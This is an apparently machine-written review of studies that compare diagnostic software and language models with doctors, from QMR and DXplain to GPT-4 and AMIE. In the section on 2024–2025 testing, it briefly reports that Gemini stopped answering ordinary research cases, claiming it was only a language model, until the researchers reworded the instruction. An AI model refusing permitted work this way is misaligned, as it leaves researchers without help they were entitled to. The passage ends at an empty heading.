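Two hypothetical programs with scores within the ranges of the 1994 study show the size of this trade-off. The first lists 20 diagnoses per case, 35% of them relevant, and finds the correct diagnosis in 60 of 100 cases. The second lists 40, 20% of them relevant, and finds it in 70. The user must discard 13 irrelevant diagnoses per case with the first program and 32 with the second. Over 100 cases, the second program produces ten more correct diagnoses and 1,900 more irrelevant ones, or 190 for each additional correct diagnosis.

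A doctor with a gravely ill patient and no idea of the cause might gladly read 190 irrelevant suggestions to find the right one, but a doctor in a crowded clinic would not, and might order unnecessary tests because of some of them. So no single ranking of the four programs could suit both doctors. The study also does not settle whether Bayes' theorem or hand-set weights worked better, because it tested only two programs of each type, and they differed in many other ways.

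### No doctors took the same test

The study did not test a separate group of doctors on the 105 summaries, so it did not measure how the programs compared with expert clinicians. A good specialist might have scored above or below the programs' retrieval rate of 52% to 71% on these cases.

The programs' scores do not fairly compare them with the ten experts, because the experts wrote the cases and their list was the standard for scoring. The experts would automatically score 100% for comprehensiveness, so scores of less than half do not mean that the programs were less than half as good as the experts.

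Doctors' scores from other studies cannot be compared directly with these programs' scores. In the INTERNIST-I evaluation, the invited discussants found 81% of the major diagnoses, but the patients were different and the scoring rule was stricter.

### A grade of C

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the study in June 1994 with an editorial by Jerome Kassirer, a co-author of the textbook *Learning Clinical Reasoning*. Kassirer titled the editorial *A report card on computer-assisted diagnosis – the grade: C*. In American schools, a C is a passing but mediocre grade.

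Berner and colleagues were more hopeful, concluding that the programs should be used by physicians who can pick out the relevant information and ignore the rest.

The two judgments are compatible. The programs deserved a modest grade as sources of answers, since they missed the correct diagnosis in 29% to 48% of cases and most of what they listed was irrelevant. They still had some value as reminders, and the best evidence for this is the two extra diagnoses per case. However, Berner and colleagues' condition is hard to meet, because the doctors best able to ignore bad suggestions are probably the experienced ones, who need the fewest reminders. A student or junior doctor has more to gain from the list but is more likely to be misled by it. The study could not show whether the benefit to these users would outweigh the harm, because only experts judged the suggestions.

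Experience with QMR also suggests that doctors needed more than medical knowledge to use such a program well. Before QMR went on sale, its developers gave free copies to doctors who attended a course of three half-days at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. Miller recalls that the doctors' ideas of what the program could do were very different from what it did. Even highly capable clinicians could not use it productively after a one-hour lecture. They had to work on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them. Miller, who received royalties from QMR, suspects that its sales eventually faltered because buyers did not get enough such training. But the low relevance of the diagnoses it suggested could equally have put buyers off.

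QMR is no longer on sale. *Differential Diagnosis Generators* (Bond, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) identified 23 programs and evaluated the four that met its criteria. Of those four, only DXplain had also been in the 1994 evaluation. On 20 test cases, with five points for the exact diagnosis, DXplain and a newer program, Isabel, tied for first with an average of 3.45. The other two averaged 2.65 and 1.70.

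## QMR on ordinary hospital admissions, 1999

In 1999, Jane Lemaire and colleagues at the University of Calgary published a test of QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-I, that used the records of patients on a general hospital ward. They gave the program only what a doctor would have known at the start. The 1994 comparison had tested QMR on summaries that experts had written about hard cases. *Software Reviews* (1997) lists a slightly later version of QMR than the Calgary study used at $495 and rates it "marginal to good".

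### How the Calgary study chose its patients

The researchers reviewed the charts of 1,144 consecutive patients admitted to a medical teaching unit at Foothills Hospital in Calgary between 1991 and 1993. They included patients who had come in for investigation of an undiagnosed illness that had begun within the previous six months, if the final diagnosis rested on objective proof. Only 154 patients (13%) qualified.

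The researchers kept easy cases among the 154, and common diseases were well represented. Twelve patients, for example, had a blood clot in the lungs.

Two members of the team copied out the findings that were available when a general internist would first have seen the patient, leaving out the admitting doctors' impressions. Two other doctors then chose which findings to enter into QMR. They worked independently and did not know the final diagnosis, a precaution that the INTERNIST-I evaluation does not mention. Both were familiar with QMR, but neither was an expert user or had helped to develop it.

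The main measure was the top-five rate, because the team considered five diagnoses a practical number for a doctor to investigate.

### Results at each cut-off

QMR listed the correct diagnosis among its first five for 62 patients when the first doctor entered the findings and for 56 when the second doctor did. This difference could easily be due to chance.

| Position of the correct diagnosis | All 154 patients | The 137 covered patients |
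|---|---|---|
| First | 23% | 26% |
| Among the first five, first doctor | 40% | 45% |
| Among the first five, second doctor | 36% | 41% |
| Anywhere on the list | 65% | 73% |

The 65% retrieval rate is close to the 64% average that Riches and colleagues calculated from nine sets of QMR results. Those results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor predictor of the rate at any particular hospital.

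QMR listed the correct diagnosis for about 100 of the 154 patients, but ranked it sixth or lower for around 40 of them. Some lists had more than 150 entries. The Calgary team thought a doctor who read such a list might get a new idea but might also order too many tests.

QMR never listed the correct diagnosis for the other 54 or so patients. Seventeen of them had a disease that was missing from the knowledge base. The other 37 had a disease that was in the knowledge base, but QMR did not list it. A larger knowledge base could therefore have prevented less than a third of these misses, although the researchers expected one to improve the program's results.

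The patients had 73 different diagnoses, and QMR's knowledge base contained 57 of them (78%). It covered 89% of the patients, because only 17 people had one of the 16 missing diseases. Riches and colleagues list this 89% as QMR's comprehensiveness, beside figures of 30% and 22% from two other studies. However, it is the share of patients whose disease was in the knowledge base, not the share of diagnoses worth considering that QMR suggested.

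The two doctors may have succeeded with different patients, even though their totals were similar. An evaluation of RECONSIDER, an earlier program for prompting doctors, suggests how much the choice of findings can matter. Users produced 797 lists of possible diagnoses for 100 consecutive first admissions to a university hospital, usually several for each patient. The correct diagnosis was among the first 40 on only 61% of the lists, but in 98 of 105 instances at least one list had it there.

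### Five patients

The Calgary team described several of the patients to show how QMR performed. One, a 75-year-old man, had a soft, fluid-filled mass on the chest wall, with cough, fever, chest pain, breathlessness and hoarseness. An X-ray showed a mass in the lining of the lung and several smaller abnormalities. QMR correctly ranked thoracic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection, first with a score of 303, ahead of lymphoma and lung cancer. Many doctors might not have thought of this diagnosis.

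A 42-year-old woman had been ill for ten days with nausea, fever, headache, aching muscles and pain in the lower abdomen. Her liver was enlarged, her abdomen was tender and her white cell count was high. QMR listed more than 200 diagnoses, and the correct one, an abscess of the fallopian tube and ovary, was number 156. Her case still counts as a success in the retrieval rate, because the correct diagnosis was on the list. Almost every finding on her chart occurs in dozens of other illnesses, so the program had little information to distinguish between them.

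The third patient, a 54-year-old man, already had several complications of diabetes. Over three days he developed arthritis, fever and night sweats and became less and less alert. He had *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria in his blood and an infected joint. QMR produced 85 diagnoses, none of them correct. The researchers thought that a clinician would have recognized the signs of a serious infection immediately, and that the program had trouble because his many complaints were all nonspecific. Several other patients in the study also had more than one disease, which may have lowered QMR's score.

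QMR's scores could be close even when its top diagnosis was right, as with a 30-year-old woman who had a textbook case of lupus, an immune disease that can affect many organs. QMR ranked lupus first among 38 diagnoses with 214 points, only six more than hemolytic uremic syndrome, a disorder of the blood and kidneys. In QMR's analysis, lupus explained all her findings except the blood in her urine and a blood test that suggested poor kidney function. The program listed lupus nephritis, the kidney form of the disease, as a related diagnosis. The Pittsburgh group had divided lupus into parts, which probably lowered its score here. An experienced internist would hardly have needed the program for this patient, although a medical student might have.

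The fifth patient, a 45-year-old woman, also had lupus. Hers was long-standing, and she had developed a thick red rash on both shins. A biopsy showed lupus panniculitis, an inflammation of the fat under the skin. QMR had no profile for this condition, so it could not have given the correct diagnosis whatever the doctors entered.

### Why the same program also scored 93%

In another test, Caratozzolo ran QMR on 27 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. QMR listed the correct diagnosis among its first five in 25 cases (93%). With so few cases the true rate could be as low as 76%, but even that is far above the 40% in Calgary.

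The most important difference was probably that Caratozzolo entered everything eventually known about each case, including the results of laboratory tests and other investigations, while the Calgary doctors had only what was available at referral.

Only 30 points separated the first and fifth diagnoses for the woman with lupus, and a single strong test result could add 40 points or more to a disease on INTERNIST-I's scale. QMR's scoring was not identical, but one informative test could plausibly move a disease from well down the list into the first five. For the woman with the abscess, a pelvic scan might have eliminated most of the 155 diagnoses ranked above the correct one.

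Gaps in QMR's disease coverage also contributed to the 53-percentage-point difference between the two studies, but much less. Excluding the 17 Calgary patients whose diseases QMR did not cover raises the first doctor's result only from 40% to 45%.

The type of case may also have helped, because a rare disease may be hard for doctors but easy for a program that compares findings with stored profiles. Actinomycosis was easier for QMR than a much more common pelvic abscess because the patient with actinomycosis had more distinctive findings. Published conferences also describe patients in far more detail than typical admission notes.

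QMR's developers had also used published conferences to check and correct the disease profiles. Miller reports that the project analyzed about 2,000 test cases over its first two decades. If any of Caratozzolo's 27 cases were among them, QMR had an advantage it lacked with the Calgary patients.

The two studies used different patients, so they cannot show how much of the gap each factor explains. A better test would be to run the same patients' cases through QMR twice, first with the findings at admission and then with all the later results.

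The Calgary result is more relevant to a doctor deciding whether to use the program, because doctors need help before the diagnosis is clear. It may still understate what a persistent user could achieve, because QMR could suggest further questions and tests, and a doctor could enter the answers and run the case again. The study did not test this, and the team recommended a study that did.

### Interns and chief residents did better

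Like the 1994 comparison, the Calgary study did not test unaided doctors on the same cases. A 1998 study of QMR as a teaching tool, by Arene and colleagues, compared the program with doctors on 40 hospital cases. Both interns and chief residents were more accurate than QMR. The researchers still thought QMR had educational value because it improved the doctors' understanding of disease.

### In the emergency department

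Doctors in an emergency department have even less information than those on a ward. In the summer of 2001, researchers at an American university hospital tested QMR and Iliad on 25 adults whose diagnosis was uncertain when they arrived. One researcher accompanied the examining doctors and students and recorded every conversation with the patient, so the team could enter details that nobody had written down. This reduced a limitation of chart-based studies, which can use only what a doctor thought worth recording.

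| Position of the emergency doctor's diagnosis | QMR | Iliad |
|---|---|---|
| Among the first five | 32% | 36% |
| Among the first ten | 44% | 51% |
| Anywhere on the list | 52% | 72% |

Iliad listed the doctor's diagnosis for five more patients than QMR did, but in a group of 25 that difference could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that both programs did as well in the emergency department as in settings with more extensive data. The figures are compatible with that but too imprecise to establish it, since QMR's true retrieval rate could have been anywhere from about 31% to 72%.

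The reference diagnosis was also weaker than in Calgary. The researchers used the emergency doctors' final diagnosis and ignored anything the hospital discovered later. The percentages therefore measure how often the programs agreed with experienced doctors who had the same information.

Entering one patient's data took 20 to 40 minutes, and the lists often had more than 30 diagnoses. Neither program could take account of the drugs a patient was taking or the order in which symptoms appeared. QMR was particularly limited in recording how long a symptom had lasted. The researchers had to leave out some findings because, even after trying several synonyms, they found no equivalent in the programs' vocabularies.

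### A consultation service

In the 1980s, the Pittsburgh group had also used QMR to offer consultations to hospital doctors in training. Bankowitz, McNeil and colleagues (1989), who included Miller, describe the results in *Effect of a Computer-Assisted General Medicine Diagnostic Consultation Service on Housestaff Diagnostic Strategy*. The doctors listed possible diagnoses before and after each consultation. Over eight weeks, 31 cases met the study's criteria.

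The consultation added a diagnosis to the doctors' list in 14 cases, changed the order of the list in another seven and ruled out a diagnosis in eight. The doctors said they would order an additional laboratory test in ten cases and cancel a test in one. They rated the consultation helpful for managing the patient in 81% of cases.

These figures show that QMR influenced the doctors, but they do not include an accuracy rate. The program may have added wrong diagnoses or ruled out correct ones. The service was also slow. Riches and colleagues report that QMR took up to 240 minutes per case in another 20-case evaluation by Bankowitz's group in 1989.

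## What happened when doctors used the programs

Most evaluations before the mid-1990s scored a program by itself. Miller and Masarie's argument against the "Greek Oracle" implied that this was the wrong test. Miller recalls the Pittsburgh group realizing that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability on a difficult case. A doctor who is stuck has usually already examined the patient and ruled out several diseases, and may need only one more fact, such as which diseases closely resemble acute gout.

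*Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes their alternative, QMR, as more interactive and more under the user's control. Miller later wrote that evaluators should ask whether "the user plus the system is better than the unaided user", a line that Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues quote in *Impact of a Computer-Based Diagnostic Decision Support Tool on the Differential Diagnoses* (2012).

### The trial of Iliad and QMR

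Friedman and colleagues applied this test between 1995 and 1998 at three American universities, none of which had helped to develop the programs. Each university supplied 24 faculty doctors, 24 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 24 fourth-year medical students. Half of each group used a version of Iliad that covered 920 diseases, and half used QMR, which covered 623. The researchers lost one participant's data, leaving 215 people.

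The 36 cases came from real patients and were hard to diagnose. After training on the program, each participant worked through nine cases, writing one list of diagnoses unaided and a second after using the program. This produced 1,935 pairs of lists. Feldman's group later reused the 36 cases to compare DXplain with language models.

| | Correct diagnosis on second list | Not on second list | Total |
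|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on first list | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Not on first list | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% after it. The net gain was 115 cases, or about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 consultations.

Participants added the correct diagnosis in 20% of the cases where they had missed it, but dropped it in 15% of the cases where they already had it. They lost one correct diagnosis for every two they gained. If they had kept all their correct diagnoses, they would have finished with the right diagnosis in 51.5% of cases, and the improvement would have been twice as large. Riches and colleagues report that participants lost the correct diagnosis in 6.3% of all cases with Iliad and 5.8% with QMR.

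The researchers also scored the quality of each list, and the average rose from 5.7 to 6.1, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). Students gained more than residents and faculty, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. Scores rose by 0.45 standard deviations with QMR and 0.20 with Iliad, even though Iliad covered more diseases. Participants dropped correct diagnoses about equally often with either program, so QMR's advantage probably came from the diagnoses participants added.

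No group reconsidered the cases without a computer, so some of the 232 gains and 117 losses may have come from reconsidering the case rather than from the computer.

### When the program had something useful to offer

In a study published in 1996, Elstein and colleagues tested Iliad on 36 real cases. Riches and colleagues note that users sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis that the program suggested. Less experienced users entered more findings.

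A program also cannot help when it has nothing useful to suggest. *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999) examined this with 108 doctors, mostly internists and family physicians, who used QMR on written cases. The three sets of eight cases differed in difficulty and in how good QMR's information was likely to be.

The doctors did better on the easier cases and on those where QMR could provide better information. They were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it. Berner and colleagues concluded that the program was reminding doctors of diagnoses, and that doctors could use a good suggestion even when irrelevant ones surrounded it. This makes the low relevance of the lists in the 1994 comparison somewhat less worrying. But all the doctors had QMR, so the study could not measure how many of these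 diagnoses they would have made without it.

### How large is an effect of 0.15?

Riches and colleagues pooled five before-and-after studies, including the 1999 trial, and found a standardized mean difference of 0.15, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.21. This measure expresses change in standard deviations so that studies using different scales can be combined. They classed values up to 0.2 as small and values of 0.7 or more as large.

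On a scale where scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.15 would move an average doctor from 50th to about 56th place among 100 unaided doctors, counting from the bottom. It is also possible to convert the figure into a share of correct diagnoses. One common method multiplies it by 1.81 to get the natural logarithm of an odds ratio:

0.15 × 1.81 = 0.27, and e^0.27 = 1.31

The odds of listing the correct diagnosis therefore rise by 31%. For a doctor who starts with a 40% chance, this raises the probability to about 47% (the odds go from 0.67 to 0.87). The 1999 trial found a similar increase. Its larger effect of 0.32 is for the quality score.

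The five studies had similar results, whereas retrieval rates in studies of programs working alone ranged from 25% to 98%. A small benefit therefore seems more certain than any particular accuracy figure. However, all five studies compared the same people before and after a consultation, so they share the weakness of that design.

One of the five studies partly removed the effect of a second look at the case. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (2006), Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues tested Isabel, which accepts findings in ordinary words, with 76 doctors and students on simulated cases of sick children. Participants could not reread a case after seeing the program's suggestions. The average number of cases in which a participant omitted an important diagnosis still fell, from 5.5 to 5.0 out of 12. Isabel reminded them of at least one important diagnosis in about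 one in eight cases.

Programs for a narrow field may help more. In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, 26 doctors each diagnosed eight children with joint and related diseases from written descriptions. Before using the software, when they could consult textbooks and search the web, they missed both the correct diagnosis and its general category in 28% of attempts. After using it, they missed both in 15%. Junior doctors again gained more than senior ones.

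### Why a correct suggestion may not help

In the 2012 DXplain study, researchers gave 20 first-year residents three cases and asked for up to three diagnoses for each. They then showed the residents DXplain's list of 15 to 20 diseases, so the residents didn't have to enter any data. The researchers had chosen cases in which the correct diagnosis came first on the list.

In the hardest case, a woman with ovarian cancer had bloating, abdominal discomfort and frequent urination. Before seeing the program's list, three of the 20 residents mentioned ovarian cancer and none put it first. Afterwards, 16 mentioned it, but only six put it first. Four still left it out, although it was at the top of the list.

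That is a large improvement. A resident who preferred a more common explanation was not necessarily careless. But the conditions were nearly ideal for the program. Feldman and colleagues, whose laboratory developed DXplain and received royalties from it, acknowledge that they picked cases in which it could help most. In most real cases, the correct diagnosis would be lower on the program's list, if it appeared at all.

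In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system* (2003), Berner, Maisiak and colleagues studied 70 residents who had two to four hours of training on QMR and two months' access to it. Each resident diagnosed four difficult cases, first unaided and then with QMR. The researchers saved the last screen each resident looked at so they could compare the resident's final answer with what the program had displayed. Changes in the residents' diagnoses depended on whether QMR listed the correct one among its first ten.

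A skilled user could have gotten QMR to list the correct diagnosis among its first 20 in every case. But residents were more likely to get QMR to display the correct diagnosis prominently if they already suspected it, probably because they then entered the findings that pointed to it. Residents who had not thought of the disease may have left those findings out.

Berner and colleagues also found that residents held strongly to their first diagnoses, a habit psychologists call anchoring. Overconfidence makes anchoring worse, because a doctor who feels sure sees no reason to consult a program. The DXplain researchers cite a study that found 41% of residents, 36% of students and 32% of faculty overconfident about diagnoses that turned out to be wrong.

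If anchoring is the problem, suggestions should work better when doctors see them before forming an opinion. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* reports a randomized trial of this idea, in which 297 family doctors each diagnosed nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking the patient any questions. Another group gave a diagnosis and then saw which other diseases they had not ruled out. The third group had no help.

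Early suggestions raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 31% compared with no help, an absolute gain of six percentage points. Late suggestions raised the odds by 10%, which could be due to chance. The trial supports showing suggestions early, but it does not prove that early suggestions are better than late ones, because the two results' uncertainty ranges overlap a good deal.

*Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* reports a later test of the same idea in a working program. In it, 34 London family doctors diagnosed 49.5% of simulated patients correctly without the program and 58.3% with it. They always used the program in the second session, so practice may explain part of the gain. With the program, they also recorded about 12 symptoms and signs per patient instead of two. As with the forms in Leeds, fuller records could have improved their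 diagnoses whatever the program suggested.

### Time, and whether doctors open the program at all

Riches and colleagues report that in a test from the 1980s, Meditel took an average of 22 minutes per case and DXplain took 30. Even at 20 minutes per case, the 17 consultations needed for one extra correct diagnosis in the 1999 trial would take nearly six hours. A doctor might accept that for a patient with a dangerous, unexplained illness, but not for every patient on a ward.

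The developers of Isabel greatly reduced the time it took to consult the program. In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (2006), Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues found that junior doctors at four British children's units typically spent 1 minute 38 seconds on each consultation with Isabel. The doctors could use it whenever they were unsure about a patient.

Doctors tried to consult Isabel 595 times in five months, or in 8.6% of their assessments, but saw its advice only 177 times. Technical problems caused many of the failed attempts. The researchers studied the cases of 104 patients in detail and called a doctor's list of diagnoses "unsafe" if it omitted one that a panel of specialists considered essential. The share of unsafe lists fell from 45.2% to 32.7% after the doctors consulted Isabel.

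The effect on the final diagnosis was much smaller. Isabel prompted doctors to consider the patient's eventual diagnosis in only three of the 104 cases. The results are consistent because an essential diagnosis is one that a doctor must rule out, and most patients turn out not to have it. Counting only correct final diagnoses would have missed most of the benefit. However, Isabel's manufacturer employed two of the researchers, and the panel relied on judgment to decide which diagnoses were essential.

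### Doctors with language models

With language models, doctors no longer have to search slowly for terms the program accepts. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether this was enough to improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. They randomly assigned 50 American doctors to use either their usual references, such as medical websites, or those references plus GPT-4.

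The doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases, which the researchers adapted from the 105 in the 1994 comparison. Nobody had published those cases, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was two percentage points, with a plausible range from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and its adjusted lead over the doctors without it was 16 points. That comparison used only three runs on six cases, and the true gap could be from 2 to 30 points.

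The programs' mistakes could explain much of why the gain was small in the 1999 trial, but not this result, because these doctors had access to a model that gave better answers than they did. Every doctor whose chat record survived used the model.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the questions mattered. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the doctors received no training and asked whatever they wanted. Doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, as the residents using QMR seem to have done. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

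Later trials had more encouraging results. In a second trial of GPT-4, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients rather than diagnose them. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) reports that the model raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues, changed how doctors and the model worked together. The doctor and a customized version of GPT-4 each assessed the case independently. The model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point, so a doctor could not simply overlook a conflicting opinion.

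The 70 clinicians in this trial averaged 75% with ordinary references, 82% when their opinion came before the model's, and 85% when it came after. The order made no significant difference. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than either combination. Structured disagreement may have helped, but this trial did not compare it with an ordinary chat window, and the 2024 trial used different doctors and a different design.

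Medical students gained far more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026). The 68 students put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases with ChatGPT-4o and 32.4% without it. Students using ChatGPT-4o also did better than the model alone. This fits the pattern from Iliad, QMR and Isabel that beginners often gain most. But the study used only three cases, so the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

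Doctors often keep a wrong diagnosis even with better models. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then saw an AI system's suggestions. They corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their wrong initial diagnoses, depending on the doctor. The equivalent figure for Iliad and QMR was 20%, on different cases. The AI system's suggestions were not always right, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

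The opposite danger is that doctors accept bad advice because it is well written. QMR's numbered list gave doctors little reason to prefer a wrong suggestion, but a language model can produce a fluent argument for one. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that a model's explanations can influence whether doctors accept its advice, and recommends measuring persuasiveness separately from correctness.

Miller and Masarie assumed the doctor would be the stronger partner. By August 2026, some researchers were asking whether a doctor still improves the result once a model is more accurate alone. By contrast, the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support doctors, not replace them, according to Medical Economics. Two of the four researchers who made the argument have commercial interests in AI that provides care without a doctor, according to epocrates.

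The evidence in this dispute comes almost entirely from written cases, and mostly from models that newer ones have replaced. In a written case, a clinician has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to include. A model working without a doctor would itself have to get that information from the patient.

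## DXplain and language models on the same 36 cases, 2025

The 36 cases from the 1999 trial of Iliad and QMR stayed unpublished, and the researchers who wrote them gave copies to the laboratory that makes DXplain. More than 20 years later, Feldman and colleagues ran the cases through the current DXplain, GPT-4 (then the model behind ChatGPT) and Google's Gemini 1.5. They tested the systems without doctors.

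### Why unpublished cases matter

If the internet text used to train a language model includes a case report and its diagnosis, the model may reproduce that diagnosis, and its score will not predict how well it would diagnose a new patient. Most earlier tests of language models on hard cases had this problem. Feldman and colleagues searched the web for their 36 cases and also queried the models, and found no sign that the cases had been published.

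DXplain's developers could have had a similar advantage, since they had owned the cases for two decades, but they report that they never used the cases to build the program. Some of the program's mistakes support this, because they came from errors in disease profiles that the developers would probably have corrected if they had worked through the cases before.

### Getting the cases into DXplain

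To prepare the cases for DXplain's fixed vocabulary, six doctors from outside the DXplain team read 18 cases each without seeing the diagnoses, so three doctors read every case. They marked all the clinical findings, then separately marked those they considered relevant to the diagnosis. The researchers kept a finding only if at least two of the three doctors had marked it. This rule made little difference to the full set of findings, since all three doctors agreed on 91% of them, but it removed about half of the findings that at least one doctor had considered relevant.

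Feldman and Hoffer, who also did not know the diagnoses, then matched the remaining findings to DXplain's dictionary of more than 6,100 terms. They treated a laboratory value within 5% of the normal limits as normal, so that trivial abnormalities would not distort the results. For example, if the upper limit for a test was 100, they entered 104 as "normal" and 110 as "high".

DXplain received four versions of each case: all findings or only the relevant ones, each with and without laboratory results. The language models received the text with and without laboratory results. The researchers told the models to act as the discussant at a hospital conference and rank at least 25 diagnoses. Halfway through the cases, Gemini stopped answering and displayed a message that it was only a language model. It resumed after the researchers reworded the instruction.

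### A small lead for DXplain

DXplain listed the correct diagnosis among its first 25 more often than either language model, but no difference reached statistical significance.

| Correct diagnosis, out of 36 cases | DXplain, all findings | DXplain, relevant findings | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 25, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
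| In the first 25, without them | 20 (56%) | 18 (50%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| In the first five, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |
| In the first five, without them | 10 (28%) | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |

The 72% comes from entering every finding. Feldman and colleagues expect a future version connected to electronic patient records to work this way, but doctors who use DXplain today enter only the findings they think relevant. With that input and the laboratory results, DXplain tied with GPT-4 at 64%. The choice of relevant findings drew on three doctors' combined judgment, which an ordinary user would not have.

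Adding laboratory results helped DXplain (using all findings) find the diagnosis in six more cases, GPT-4 in eight more and Gemini in seven more. The patients were the same with and without these results, so easier cases can't explain the improvement. This makes it more likely that test results also accounted for much of the difference between QMR's scores on Calgary admissions and on published conferences.

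The instructions may partly explain GPT-4's low top-five rate. Feldman and colleagues cite an earlier test by Rutledge, in which GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis among its first six in 61% of the same 36 cases. They consider this consistent with their own figure of 64%, but that figure is for a list of 25. Their top-five rate for GPT-4 was only 36%, and one extra place is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 percentage points. Asking for at least 25 diagnoses may have produced a broader list with a less careful order. The results may also differ because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If Rutledge's figure better reflects GPT-4's ability, GPT-4 ranked diagnoses considerably better than DXplain.

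### Different misses

When a success on any version of a case counted, DXplain found 27 diagnoses, GPT-4 found 24 and Gemini found 22. DXplain found seven that GPT-4 missed, and GPT-4 found four that DXplain missed. If coin tosses had decided those 11 cases, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time, so the results are weak evidence that either system was better.

DXplain missed nine of the 36 diagnoses, six of which were found by at least one of the two language models. Together, the three systems found 33. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two kinds of software, although a doctor would then have up to 75 diagnoses to read, 25 from each system.

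DXplain's knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses, so none of its nine misses came from a lack of coverage. Feldman and colleagues give several other reasons.

Some patients had a rare disease but only nonspecific findings, such as fever, chills and anemia. When many diseases fit the findings about equally well, DXplain ranks the common ones first. This is sensible for most patients, but it can push a rare disease out of the first 25. Some versions of DXplain show the leading rare diseases in a separate list.

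Errors in the knowledge base caused other misses. One patient had cryoglobulinemia, a disorder in which certain blood proteins clump together in the cold. The patient's blood contained an abnormal antibody that DXplain's profile of the disease did not include. Another patient had an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and had been in pain for three weeks. DXplain's profile of dissection counted symptoms lasting that long too heavily against the diagnosis.

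In another case, the findings pointed away from the correct diagnosis. The patient had bleeding around the brain but none of the classic signs, and had been ill for two weeks, which is unusually long. The case description also reported that a brain scan, the most relevant test, had shown no such bleeding, so a program would have had to ignore that result to rank the diagnosis highly.

DXplain's developers can correct a faulty profile once they find it. The program also shows users which findings support each diagnosis, whereas the language models typically did not reliably explain how they had reached theirs. Language models could take over DXplain's slow data entry. Feldman and colleagues report preliminary work in which a language model extracted findings from a written case and matched them to DXplain's terms.

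The researchers work for the laboratory that makes DXplain, so they had an interest in the result. They tested the language models in March 2024 and expected the findings to change as newer models appeared.

### AMIE on hospital conferences

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025). Google made AMIE by further training PaLM 2, a general language model, on medical questions, conversations between doctors and patients, and summaries of patient records.

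The 302 test cases came from the same series of Massachusetts General Hospital conferences that the Pittsburgh group had used for INTERNIST-I. That group had to discard more than half of its cases because INTERNIST-I's knowledge base lacked a major diagnosis. AMIE has no fixed list of diseases, so McDuff and colleagues had to exclude only the 7% of cases that were mainly about treatment.

Twenty internists were paired by similar experience. Both members of a pair read the same cases and listed three to ten diagnoses unaided. For each case, one then revised the list using web searches and other references, while the other could also use AMIE. Specialists who had read the full case reports judged the lists without knowing who or what had produced them.

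| | Correct diagnosis first | Among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Doctors usually listed about six diagnoses, and AMIE listed ten. When the researchers cut AMIE's list to the length of the doctor's list for each case, its score hardly changed, so the longer lists do not explain AMIE's lead.

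Doctors in the search group also had a second look at each case, a comparison that the 1999 trial lacked. Their top-ten rate rose from about 36% to 44%, while the rate in the AMIE group rose from about 31% to 52%. AMIE's advantage over search is about seven percentage points if we compare final scores, or 12 if we compare gains. The lower figure is safer because the AMIE group's larger gain may be partly due to a starting rate that was low by chance.

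Doctors using AMIE added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases, about 35% of those where they had missed it, and dropped it in 11, about 12% of those where they had included it. Doctors using Iliad or QMR, on different cases, added the correct diagnosis in 20% of the cases where they had missed it and dropped it in 15% of those where they had included it.

The doctors still did worse with AMIE than AMIE did alone. In interviews, they said they stayed attached to their first list of diagnoses. Some found that their follow-up questions could lead the model toward unsupported conclusions. One doctor thought AMIE helped most with simpler cases that had a telltale sign, and that in complex cases it reasoned from isolated symptoms.

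All 302 cases had already been published, so some of them might have been in PaLM 2's training text. McDuff and colleagues checked the cases for overlap with that text. On the 56 cases with no overlap, AMIE's top-ten rate was 55.4%, compared with 34.6% for unaided doctors, so memorized cases cannot account for most of AMIE's lead.

McDuff and colleagues were still cautious about using AMIE alone, partly because a doctor seeing a new patient would not have an account as complete and orderly as the one in a published conference.

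### Accuracy in late 2026

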